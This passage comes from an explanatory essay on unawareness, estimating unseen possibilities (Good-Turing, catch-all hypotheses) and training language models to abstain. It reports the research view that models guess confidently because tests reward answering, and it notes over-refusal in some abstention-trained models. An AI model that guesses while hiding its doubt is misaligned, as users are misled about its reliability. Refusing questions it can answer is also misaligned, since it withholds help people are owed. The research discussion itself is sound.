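Fritz and Lederman therefore apply the conditions only at the states that represent situations the economist wants to describe. In one of their examples, only state 1 of four represents such a situation. At state 1, the person cannot rule out any of the four states and cannot conceive of any distinction between states 2, 3 and 4, so she is unaware of the event {2}. Even so, all the conditions hold at state 1. At state 3 she would know that she was unaware of {2}, which violates KU introspection, but state 3 is not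 meant to describe a real person.

It is hard to imagine being in state 3. Fritz and Lederman reply that such states need no interpretation beyond their role in specifying what the person at state 1 does not know. This seems a fair answer for a mathematical model, but it gives up the idea that states are possibilities as the person herself sees them.

They then prove an impossibility result of their own, which applies even at a single state. They assume that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. Suppose that someone is aware of an event E. In the standard model, E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", so she is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of ∅, so she is also aware of ∅. For any event F, ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F", so she is aware of F too, which means that anyone aware of one event is aware of every event.

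Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by rejecting the assumption about "and" for some kinds of awareness. "There is a black hole and there is no black hole" is true at no state, and neither is "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", so in the standard model they are the same event. A person can conceive of that event by thinking about sheep, without having any concept of a black hole.

They distinguish conceiving of something from attending to it and from being able to process a sentence about it. In the original Holmes story, a police inspector has not noticed that the dog did nothing in the night. He has all the concepts he needs and only has to turn his attention to it. The same inspector might understand every word of a very long sentence but be unable to work out what it says. The assumption about "and" is more plausible for processing, so the new result may still rule out standard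 models of processing.

### Partial states and a weaker condition

Holliday keeps the ordinary logic of events and instead weakens plausibility. His states can be incomplete. In his version of the Watson story, one state leaves open whether the dog barks, and two more detailed states settle it. If the dog stays silent, Watson is aware only of the state that leaves the question open, so he cannot draw the distinction between barking and not barking.

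Under the second half of plausibility, a person unaware of E does not know that she does not know E. Holliday requires this only when "she does not know E" is false at some state. In step 2 of the proof, E is her own unawareness of the lawsuit. She can never know this, so "she does not know E" is true at every state, Holliday's requirement does not apply, and the proof fails.

The exception arises because a model of events treats statements that are true at the same states as the same event. Watson knows that it is either raining or not raining, which is true at every state. "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is also true at every state, so Watson knows it too, without ever having thought of it in those terms. Holliday compares this to a child who is aware of the number 1 but not of 7,919, although 7,919 divided by itself is 1.

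Holliday's model describes awareness of events but not of sentences, which would require a further layer. Its advantage is that it can represent an investor who is certain that a firm is profitable when the firm is hiding its losses through a sophisticated fraud. She has thought about the firm's profits but is wrong about them, perhaps partly because she is unaware of that kind of fraud. Confident error and unawareness are therefore separate conditions in the model, and unawareness can help to explain confident error.

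These authors disagree about which assumption to give up, but none treats unawareness as a low probability. Even Fritz and Lederman, who keep the standard states, leave the probability a person uses to make a choice undefined for any event she is not attending to.

### Reasoning from a fixed list of hypotheses

The same difficulty affects anyone who divides all their probability among a fixed list of explanations. For example, a doctor might know of only two causes of a fever, flu and a certain bacterial infection, and be perfectly calibrated on patients who have one or the other. When a patient arrives with a third disease that she has never thought of, she gives flu 70% and the infection 30%, which leaves no probability for the actual disease. If all her earlier patients had flu or the infection, she would have found no sign of this problem in her record.

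More evidence may make matters worse. Suppose the patient has a strange rash, which appears in one flu patient in 1,000 and in one patient in 10,000 with the infection. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives

P(flu | rash) = (0.7 × 0.001) / (0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.96

The rash fits neither flu nor the infection, yet it has raised her confidence in flu from 70% to 96%. This is because the formula only compares the hypotheses on her list, and flu explains the rash less badly. The small denominator might make her suspicious, since she expected such a rash in only about 7 patients in 10,000, but patients with ordinary flu have odd symptoms too.

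If a colleague tells her about the third disease, she can assign it some probability by scaling down the other two, perhaps keeping them in the ratio of seven to three. Her old probabilities do not determine how much to assign. She could also have reserved some probability for "something else", and statisticians have ways of estimating how much.

### Whether a language model has such a list

A language model may seem to have no missing hypotheses, because it can produce any sequence of tokens and, in the usual design, gives every token a probability above zero at every step. A model trained only on text from before 1850 would therefore give some tiny probability to "uranium ore is radioactive", since it could spell "radioactive" from smaller tokens. On this view, a model can be extremely doubtful of a claim but never unaware of it.

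But being able to produce a sentence is different from having the idea it expresses. A machine that typed letters at random would also have some chance of producing any sentence. Besides, the probability that the model assigns to the sentence is the probability that a text continues that way, not the probability that the ore is radioactive.

Someone can form infinitely many sentences and still be unaware of some possibilities. Schipper describes a common rule in the logic of awareness, that a person is aware of a sentence if and only if she is aware of every basic statement in it. Under this rule, someone who has thought only of the innovation can use "not", "and" and "knows that" to form infinitely many sentences about it, but none about the lawsuit. Holliday gives a mathematical example, an agent who can conceive of every finite sequence of coin flips, of which there are infinitely many,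 but of no infinite sequence.

Whether this describes a language model depends on what its basic statements are. If they are built from tokens, the model has all of them from the start. If they are built from concepts it formed in training, some could be missing, though it might be able to put a new concept together from old ones, as people presumably did with radioactivity. Logicians stipulate the basic statements in their models, so the theorems don't show which reading is right. Schipper notes that the rule can be questioned, because a person may have all the parts of a thought and fail to connect them.

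A prompt can also change the information available to a model. Dekel and colleagues make a similar point about a doctor who, fifty years earlier, had not foreseen AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. Similarly, a user who asks about "entermolecule chemistry" supplies the model with the term.

The distinction between attending to a possibility and being able to conceive of one helps sort the other cases. A model that names a year for Einstein's second Nobel Prize may have learned that he won only one. If so, its failure resembles the inspector's, and a reminder may be enough to correct it. An unrecorded birthday is an ordinary missing fact about a person the question names. Neither case requires a concept the model lacks, so the argument about unawareness gives no reason to think that abstention training must fail on them. If the argument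 applies to language models at all, it applies to possibilities that the prompt doesn't suggest and the model can't construct for itself.

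## The view that the amount missing can be estimated

A person may have good reason to think she has overlooked some possibilities even if she cannot name them, and she can sometimes estimate how often she will run into them. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an academic author who is in a similar position with his own mistakes. He believes every statement in his new book, but readers found errors in his earlier books, among statements he had also believed, so he expects that something in the new one is false too.

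Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively concluded that the beliefs are rational individually but not together, which awkwardly implies that the author ought to change his mind about something. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, replies that the author does not contradict himself, because the context changes between the preface and the body of the book, and this changes which possibilities of error he means to rule out.

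Treating belief as a matter of degree removes much of the tension. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore be 99% sure of each claim and about 95% sure that at least one is wrong. Fine's theorem about finite lists of questions doesn't rule this out, because it limits what an ideal reasoner can *know*, and the author needs only a well-supported belief.

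He cannot use this belief to find the error. Clarke borrows a game from the philosopher Richard Foley in which nine of ten cups cover a pea. The player bets "pea" or "no pea" on each cup, winning $1 for a right answer and paying $1 for a wrong one. The best strategy is to bet "pea" on all ten, which guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. If she bet "no pea" on one cup chosen at random, her average profit would fall to $6.40. If the rules let her pass on that cup instead, she would average $7.20. If each mistake cost more than $9, she would do best to pass on every cup. Knowing how many errors to expect can justify more or less caution with all the cups, but it gives her no reason to treat one cup differently from another.

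### Knowing that one is unaware of something

In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo devised a logic for describing people who suspect that there are things they have never thought of. In one of their examples, a family doctor refers a patient to a cancer specialist. She knows the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient and that she is unaware of, but she cannot say what they are.

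In the table, A means "the doctor is aware of", X means "the doctor knows" and ∃x means "there is some x such that".

| Formula | Meaning | Can it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| X(∃x ¬Ax) | She knows that there is something she is unaware of | Yes |
| ∃x X(¬Ax) | There is some particular thing that she knows she is unaware of | No |

The second formula fails because the doctor would have to be aware of the thing to know anything about her awareness of it. This is the KU introspection condition in the unawareness theorem, and the first formula is compatible with it.

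Under the usual assumptions about awareness, the original logic meant that the doctor had to be certain either that she was aware of everything or that she wasn't. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, fixed this by giving each possible world its own language. The doctor might consider two worlds possible, one whose language contains only the terms she is aware of and another whose language contains extra terms. The extra terms are only labels to her, and swapping two of them changes nothing she knows.

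She can still have some information about what a label stands for, such as that the specialist knows it is true. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that when people have enough such information, they invent a name for the thing and add the name to their language.

The logic shows that the doctor's modesty is coherent, but she is modest because she knows specialists exist, just as the author is modest because of his record of past corrections. Neither reason indicates how much is missing. Statisticians estimate that amount from how often rare things appear.

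### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Suppose a naturalist catches n butterflies at random from a large population. The *missing mass* is the share of the population that belongs to species she has not caught. It is also the chance that her next butterfly will be of a new species. She has no specimens of those species, but she can estimate their combined share from the species she has caught only once:

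missing mass ≈ Φ₁ / n

where Φ₁ is the number of species that appear exactly once in the sample. If she has 1,000 butterflies and 60 of the species appear once, the chance that the next butterfly will be of a new species is about 60/1,000, or 6%.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short explanation. If we take one butterfly out of the collection and treat it as the next catch, it would be new only if none of the other 999 belongs to its species, which means the species appears once in the full collection. If we repeat this for every butterfly, 60 of the 1,000 would have been new. The naturalist caught the butterflies at random, so each was equally likely to have come last.

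The algebra is also short. If a species x makes up a share p(x) of the population, the chance of catching it exactly once in n attempts is n × p(x) × (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all species and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

E[Φ₁ / n] = Σ p(x) (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the chance that species x is absent from the first n − 1 butterflies and the next one belongs to it. The sum is the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. So the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample of n − 1 butterflies. For the full sample it is too high on average, but by at most 1/n, which here is a tenth of a percentage point.

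A single estimate can be further out. Kalai and colleagues, who use the method to prove a lower bound on hallucination, state a guarantee that holds whatever the proportions of the species. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80 / n)

For 1,000 butterflies, this comes to about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to be much help when the estimate is 6%. For 100,000, it is about 1.6 points. The error will usually be smaller than this, because the guarantee has to cover the least favourable population.

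### Butterflies and Shakespeare's vocabulary

The naturalist may also want to know how many new species she will find. In the early 1940s a real one, Corbet, returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount, he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher gave an answer that Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later improved into a remarkably simple sum:

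118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

To see where the alternating signs come from, suppose that two years of trapping catch a certain species λ times on average. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching it exactly i times is e^(−λ) λⁱ / i!. The chance of missing it on the first trip and catching it on the second is then

e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) λ − e^(−λ) λ²/2! + e^(−λ) λ³/3! − …

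The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times on one trip. Adding these terms up over all species gives the expected number of species caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. Corbet's table gave an estimate of each number.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. He used 14,376 of these different words only once. The Good-Turing estimate therefore gives a chance of about 1.6% that the next word of a newly discovered work would be one he had not used before. Efron and Thisted estimated that newly discovered works as long as all the known ones together would contain about 11,460 new words, with an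 expected error of less than 150.

They also estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, but the word counts could not set an upper limit. He could have known a million more words, each so rare that he would use it on average once in a million bodies of work the size of the surviving one. We would expect only about one of them to appear in the known works, so the word counts would be almost the same with or without them. Language Log's *Why estimating vocabulary size by counting words is (nearly) impossible* (2015) makes the general point that the Good-Turing method is much better at estimating the chance of meeting something new than at estimating how many new things there are.

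Predictions also become unreliable when the future sample is much larger than the past one. If the second trip is t times as long as the first, the alternating sum multiplies the successive counts by t, t², t³ and so on, and it swings wildly once t is greater than 1. Orlitsky and colleagues found a way to damp the swings that works for t up to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of the first sample, and proved that no method can do substantially better. Collecting ten times as much data therefore raises the largest workable t by only a fixed amount.

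Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version of the sum to language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, and checked the answers against Wikipedia and two specialist sites. GPT-4o named 702 genuine theorems and the older GPT-3.5 named 868. But GPT-4o ranked higher on the estimated total, which includes theorems a model has not yet produced, with 1,189 to GPT-3.5's 1,064. The nine models had named between 19% and 84% of their estimated totals.

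This is an estimate of what the models know but have not said, which is almost the opposite of an unknown unknown. It also depends on the outside check. Without it, if a model invented a different theorem each time, many items would appear only once, and the formula would give a high estimate of unexpressed knowledge.

### When the source changes

All these estimates assume that future items come from the same source as past ones. Efron and Thisted call this assumption crucial and say they would not expect their results to hold if newly discovered works of Shakespeare were all business letters.

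Suppose the naturalist caught her 1,000 butterflies in a lowland forest and now moves her traps up a mountain, where 40% of the butterflies belong to species that do not live in the lowlands. The chance that her next catch is new is at least 40%, but the estimate from her notebook is still 6%. A larger lowland sample would only have made her more confident of the wrong figure. The same problem arises without any move if some species never enter her traps, because the estimate is only the chance that the traps will catch something new and doesn't cover the rest of the forest.

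The estimate also requires the naturalist to recognize a new species when she catches one. If she confidently mistakes it for a common species that it closely resembles, she will record another specimen of the common one. That record adds to her total catch but not to the count of species seen once, so her estimate of the missing mass will go down slightly.

The method could still be useful to a developer who is training a model to abstain. If an expert sorted 1,000 randomly chosen user questions into kinds and found that 60 kinds appeared exactly once, the developer could expect about 6% of similar questions to be of a kind not in the sample. That might justify collecting more examples. But the estimate would not identify which incoming questions belonged to the 6%, and it could be out of date as soon as people started using the model for something else.

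### Theories nobody has thought of

The history of science offers evidence about how often scientists overlook theories, though theories are harder to count than butterflies. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the ones then accepted. This matters because scientists often argue for a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they have considered.

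Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century biology. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and produce similar parts in the offspring. On Stanford's account, Darwin never seriously conceived of the alternative that parent and offspring are alike because both develop from the same line of hereditary material. August Weismann did think of a continuous line of hereditary material, but he supposed that it was divided among the cells of an embryo as they became specialized. He overlooked the possibility that each cell keeps all the hereditary material and uses only some of it.

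Stanford reasons that if such able scientists missed serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too. This is again an inference from past to future, and critics dispute whether science has stayed similar enough to support it. Ludwig Fahrbach, who objects to historical arguments of this kind, argues that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent and nineteenth-century failures are a poor sample. Stanford has replied that modern funding and peer review may make scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives than their predecessors were.

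Both points seem reasonable, but there is no obvious way to turn them into a percentage, because nobody has a random sample of theories in which to count those seen only once. Stanford's argument is best taken as a warning about theories that scientists support mainly by elimination. A physicist who accepts it has a reason to look for alternatives, but she can't use it to identify which of her theories is false.

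### Reserving probability for "something else"

One way to act on the warning is to add the hypothesis that none of the others on the list is true. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, and Abner Shimony proposed it in 1970 as part of a Bayesian account of science. The doctor who knew of only two causes of a fever gave flu 70% and a bacterial infection 30%. If she reserves 5% for the catch-all and scales down the others in proportion, flu gets 66.5% and the infection 28.5%.

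The difficulty comes when the patient develops the strange rash, which appears in one flu patient in 1,000 and in one patient in 10,000 with the infection. To apply Bayes' rule, the doctor also needs to know how often it appears in patients who have "something else", and the result depends almost entirely on the number she chooses:

| Assumed chance of the rash, given something else | Probability of something else after seeing the rash |
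|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% |

The doctor can use medical knowledge to estimate this chance for a named disease. But "something else" covers every disease she has not thought of, so the chance of the rash is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that the corresponding number in science cannot be estimated, because that would require predicting which theories scientists will one day propose. He recommended comparing only the named hypotheses. In the doctor's case, flu is about 23 times as likely as the infection, whichever row of the table is correct, but she cannot tell from that comparison whether the patient has either disease.

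The catch-all is the only proposal here that could flag an individual case. If the bottom row were right, the doctor should stop treating this patient for flu and call a specialist. She might have some basis for choosing that row if unusual rashes had often turned out to have causes she hadn't considered. But that history gives her a usable number only if the diseases she still hasn't thought of resemble those that surprised her before, so the catch-all relies on the same assumption as the Good-Turing estimate.

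### Revising when a new possibility appears

Suppose the specialist now tells her about a third disease. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. The new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones stay the same:

P′(flu) / P′(infection) = P(flu) / P(infection)

where P is the doctor's probability before she hears of the disease and P′ is her probability afterwards. If she started with 70% and 30% and now gives the new disease 20%, she should give flu 56% and the infection 24%. The name comes from the fact that ordinary updating also preserves the ratios between possibilities that survive the evidence, but it removes possibilities where this rule adds them. The 20% still has to come from medical evidence or judgment.

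Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Friendship now seems more likely, relative to an affair, than it did before.

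Supporters of the rule can answer that you first became aware of a possibility, which should leave the ratio unchanged, and then reconsidered the evidence of the visit, which may change it. This answer preserves the rule but makes it less useful, because someone must decide in each case which part of a change of mind comes from awareness and which from evidence. Steele and Stefánsson's more modest view, that the ratios should stay the same only when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare, seems right. If the third disease looks very like flu, for instance, the doctor may have mistaken it for flu in earlier patients, and flu should lose a larger share of its probability than the infection does.

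On either view, the doctor can revise her probabilities only after the specialist names the disease. Until then, reverse Bayesianism gives her no reason to doubt that this patient has flu.

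## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

On one view of language models, many of their false statements are guesses like those of a student in an exam. Unlike the doctor, who missed the third disease because it had never occurred to her, the student knows that she doesn't know the answer. She guesses because a blank earns nothing and a guess might be right. On this view, a model also registers some doubt but answers anyway, because its training and the tests that developers use to compare models both reward answering. If this view is right, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" by changing what earns a reward.

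Kalai and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. Before they made it, other researchers had taught models to abstain, with some success.

### Labelling questions by what the model gets right

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blamed the usual way of training by example. It supplies an answer to every question, including questions about facts the model never learned, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact. Their alternative works as follows:

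1. Ask the pretrained model every question in a training set once, and check its answers.
2. After the correct answer to each question, add a line asking whether the model is sure.
3. Complete that line with "I am sure" if the model got the question right, and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong.
4. Train the model to reproduce the resulting text.

The trained model answers a new question and then states whether it is sure, so a developer can withhold the unsure answers.

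Zhang and colleagues tried this on three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, small by present standards. They trained on half the subjects in two question sets and tested on the other half. Their score is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On the new subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary training by example in four of six comparisons. The largest model's score improved from 64 to 77 on one question set and from 67 to 77 on the other, while the smaller models' scores changed by less than four points in either direction.

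The researchers also trained models on five question sets together and found an improvement on a sixth, so they called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. On questions that contradict common sense or mention invented concepts, the R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of the time. The other models refused at most 35% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to. These refusal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

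A variant of the method sorts the training questions without checking the model's answers, though the training text still includes the correct answers. It asks the model each question ten times and attaches "I am unsure" to the half with the most varied answers. In all twelve comparisons, this beat a conventionally trained model that answered each *test* question ten times and used how well those answers agreed as its confidence. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, because agreement on the test question ought to be a more direct measure of doubt. R-Tuning became a standard method, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) cites its broad adoption as a reason for using it on models that consult documents.

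Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used a stricter test of knowledge. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chatbot from 2023, roughly 88,000 trivia questions ten times each, and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then trained the model to give one of its own right answers to each known question, and to answer every other question with a fixed sentence saying that it was beyond the model's knowledge. The table gives the results on 11,313 new questions.

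| Method | Answered correctly | Rightly declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect performance | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| An instruction in the prompt | 37% | 30% | 67% |
| Training by example | 29% | 46% | 75% |
| Training on preferences | 39% | 39% | 78% |
| Picking the best of ten replies | 38% | 41% | 79% |

Training by example cut wrong answers to 6% of all questions, but also made the model decline 43% of the questions it knew. Training on preferences corrected much of this. The researchers marked the right answer as better than "I don't know" for questions the model knew, and "I don't know" as better than the model's wrong answer for questions it didn't.

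The training partly carried over to other questions. On real Google searches, the total rose from 61% with an instruction to 70% with training by example. On questions about invented entities, the model refused 92% of the time with the instruction alone and 98% of the time with training.

When Cheng and colleagues used labels based on the mistakes of two other models, the trivia total fell from 75% to 69% and 62%. We would expect this drop if the model had been learning about its own knowledge and not just which questions look hard. But the borrowed labels also contained more refusals, which alone may have made the model too cautious.

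Cheng and colleagues say they aim to turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns, but they count every wrong answer as an unknown unknown, even if the model's ten answers were all different. That definition includes the birthday for which DeepSeek-V3 guessed three different dates, although the disagreement among its guesses was already a sign of doubt, which training could use.

### A token for "I don't know"

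Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, taught abstention during extra pretraining on ordinary text, which requires no questions or labels. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary. Normally, the training target at each step puts all the probability on the token that actually came next. In their method, if the model's favourite was a different token, a share λ of the target moves to the new token:

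λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the right token / probability of the favourite)

Suppose the text says "Paris is the capital of France", and for the last word the model gives "Germany" a probability of 60% and "France" 30%. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% "I don't know". If "France" is already the most likely word, λ is zero, and an added penalty reduces the model's use of the new "I don't know" token.

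Cohen and colleagues call λ an uncertainty factor, but it doesn't quite measure uncertainty. If a model spreads its probability evenly across all dates for a stranger's birthday, the right date is about as likely as the model's top choice, so λ is close to zero. If the model puts 98% on a wrong date, λ is close to its maximum of one half. The method therefore acts most strongly on confident errors the model makes on the training text, though this doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid other confident errors later.

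They tested Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on several sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 52% to 72.5%, while the share of all questions answered correctly stayed at 52%. On PopQA, another set, the share of attempts that were right rose from 35.5% to 78%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Sampling several answers from the original model and abstaining when they disagreed in meaning did nearly as well on TriviaQA, where 68.5% of attempts were right, and somewhat worse on PopQA, at 69%, with about the same number of right answers on each.

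The training was also fragile. Without the limit of one half and the added penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere. In 68.5% of 200 remaining failures that the researchers examined, the trained Mistral model gave the same wrong answer as the original model.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the reward for abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a method that samples a group of replies to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It compares two scoring rules:

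| Reply | Two-way score | Three-way score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a group of eight replies contains seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". The two-way rule gives all eight −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way rule gives the abstention 0, well above the group's average of −0.875, so training makes abstaining more likely.

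Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report an earlier experiment of theirs that tested the effect of the reward on three open models and two question sets. They trained some copies of each model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and others with a penalty for errors. They then scored all the copies by giving 0.2 or 0.4 for a right answer, taking away 0.8 or 0.6 for a wrong one, and giving nothing for abstaining. The copies trained with a penalty did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. These differences are large on this scale and support the claim that rewards drive guessing. Even so, the penalized copies averaged above zero in only one of the six comparisons, and a model that never answered would have scored zero.

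Terven and colleagues also point out that a model has to abstain occasionally before this kind of training can reinforce abstaining. If every reply in a group is an answer, raising the penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally, so no reply gains an advantage over the others.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

All these methods try to correct a habit the model already has. To explain where the habit comes from, Kalai and colleagues consider a model whose pretraining text contains no errors. They show that such a model will still produce falsehoods, because producing valid statements is in a certain sense harder than recognizing them.

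Consider a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training source and the other half are errors picked at random. A judge has to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as the judge if we count it as accepting a text whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

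The error rate on the left is the chance that the model generates a falsehood. |V| is the number of valid texts. δ is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the items. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test.

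The judge can also reject a valid text when the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the share of the model's output that falls below the threshold is about the same as the share of real text that does. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

For example, suppose the model has never seen a stranger's birthday and gives each day a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the judge rejects every date, including the right one. If real text always gives the right date, that date makes up half the test, so the judge gets half the items wrong. With two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

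A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, which the theorem allows. All of that model's output would lie above the threshold and none of the real text would, so δ would be 1 and the inequality would set no minimum error rate. The theorem applies only to models whose output resembles real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

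Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. Calibration here means that the model's output matches real text, not that its confidence matches its accuracy. They say a model trained to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated in this sense, so the proof doesn't rule out eliminating hallucination after pretraining.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where one person's date gives no clue to another's, Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common the errors will be. They use the Good-Turing estimate, with facts in place of butterflies, because a model can only guess the facts it has never seen. With a probability of at least 99%,

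error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give a fact appearing nowhere else, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples and δ equal to zero, the correction terms come to about two percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 18%.

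The same reasoning explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since training text repeats them constantly. It doesn't explain why models have often invented references, even though the titles of real books and articles also appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

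In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues explain that language models make mistakes in counting letters because they process text as tokens, which are a poor representation for that task. In ten separate attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. No fact is missing here, so the bound based on facts seen once in the training text does not apply.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

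Developers could remove much of the guessing after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues agree that several methods reduce it. They argue that guessing persists because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Because developers choose data, designs and finished models partly by these scores, they keep favouring models that guess.

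Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four public rankings and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score only 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may score 5 or 6.

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

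| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, even though it makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models are prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy.

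GPT-5-mini's results also suggest that it was good at choosing when to abstain. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it attempted roughly another 62% of the test, but its accuracy on the whole test rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. This is strong evidence that the model could tell, to some extent, which questions it could answer, and that its instructions affected whether it used that ability.

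### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right will score p on average if it answers. It should therefore answer only if

p > t

A penalty for errors has the same effect. If an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if p > L/(1 + L). The two rules agree when

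t = L/(1 + L), or equivalently L = t/(1 − t)

Suppose t is 0.75, so that abstaining earns three quarters of a point. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. The equivalent penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the same guess would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, compared with 0 for abstaining. Whether the 60% guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty:

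| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Average score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues credit the principle to work on error penalties going back to 1970. The three-way reward in *TruthRL* uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so it encourages a model to answer whenever it has a more than 50% chance of being right.

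No single threshold suits every question. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which put the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large, as students do in exams with different marking schemes. The researchers want to add these rules to the main existing tests, because developers pay less attention to separate tests of hallucination.

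### An experiment with stated penalties

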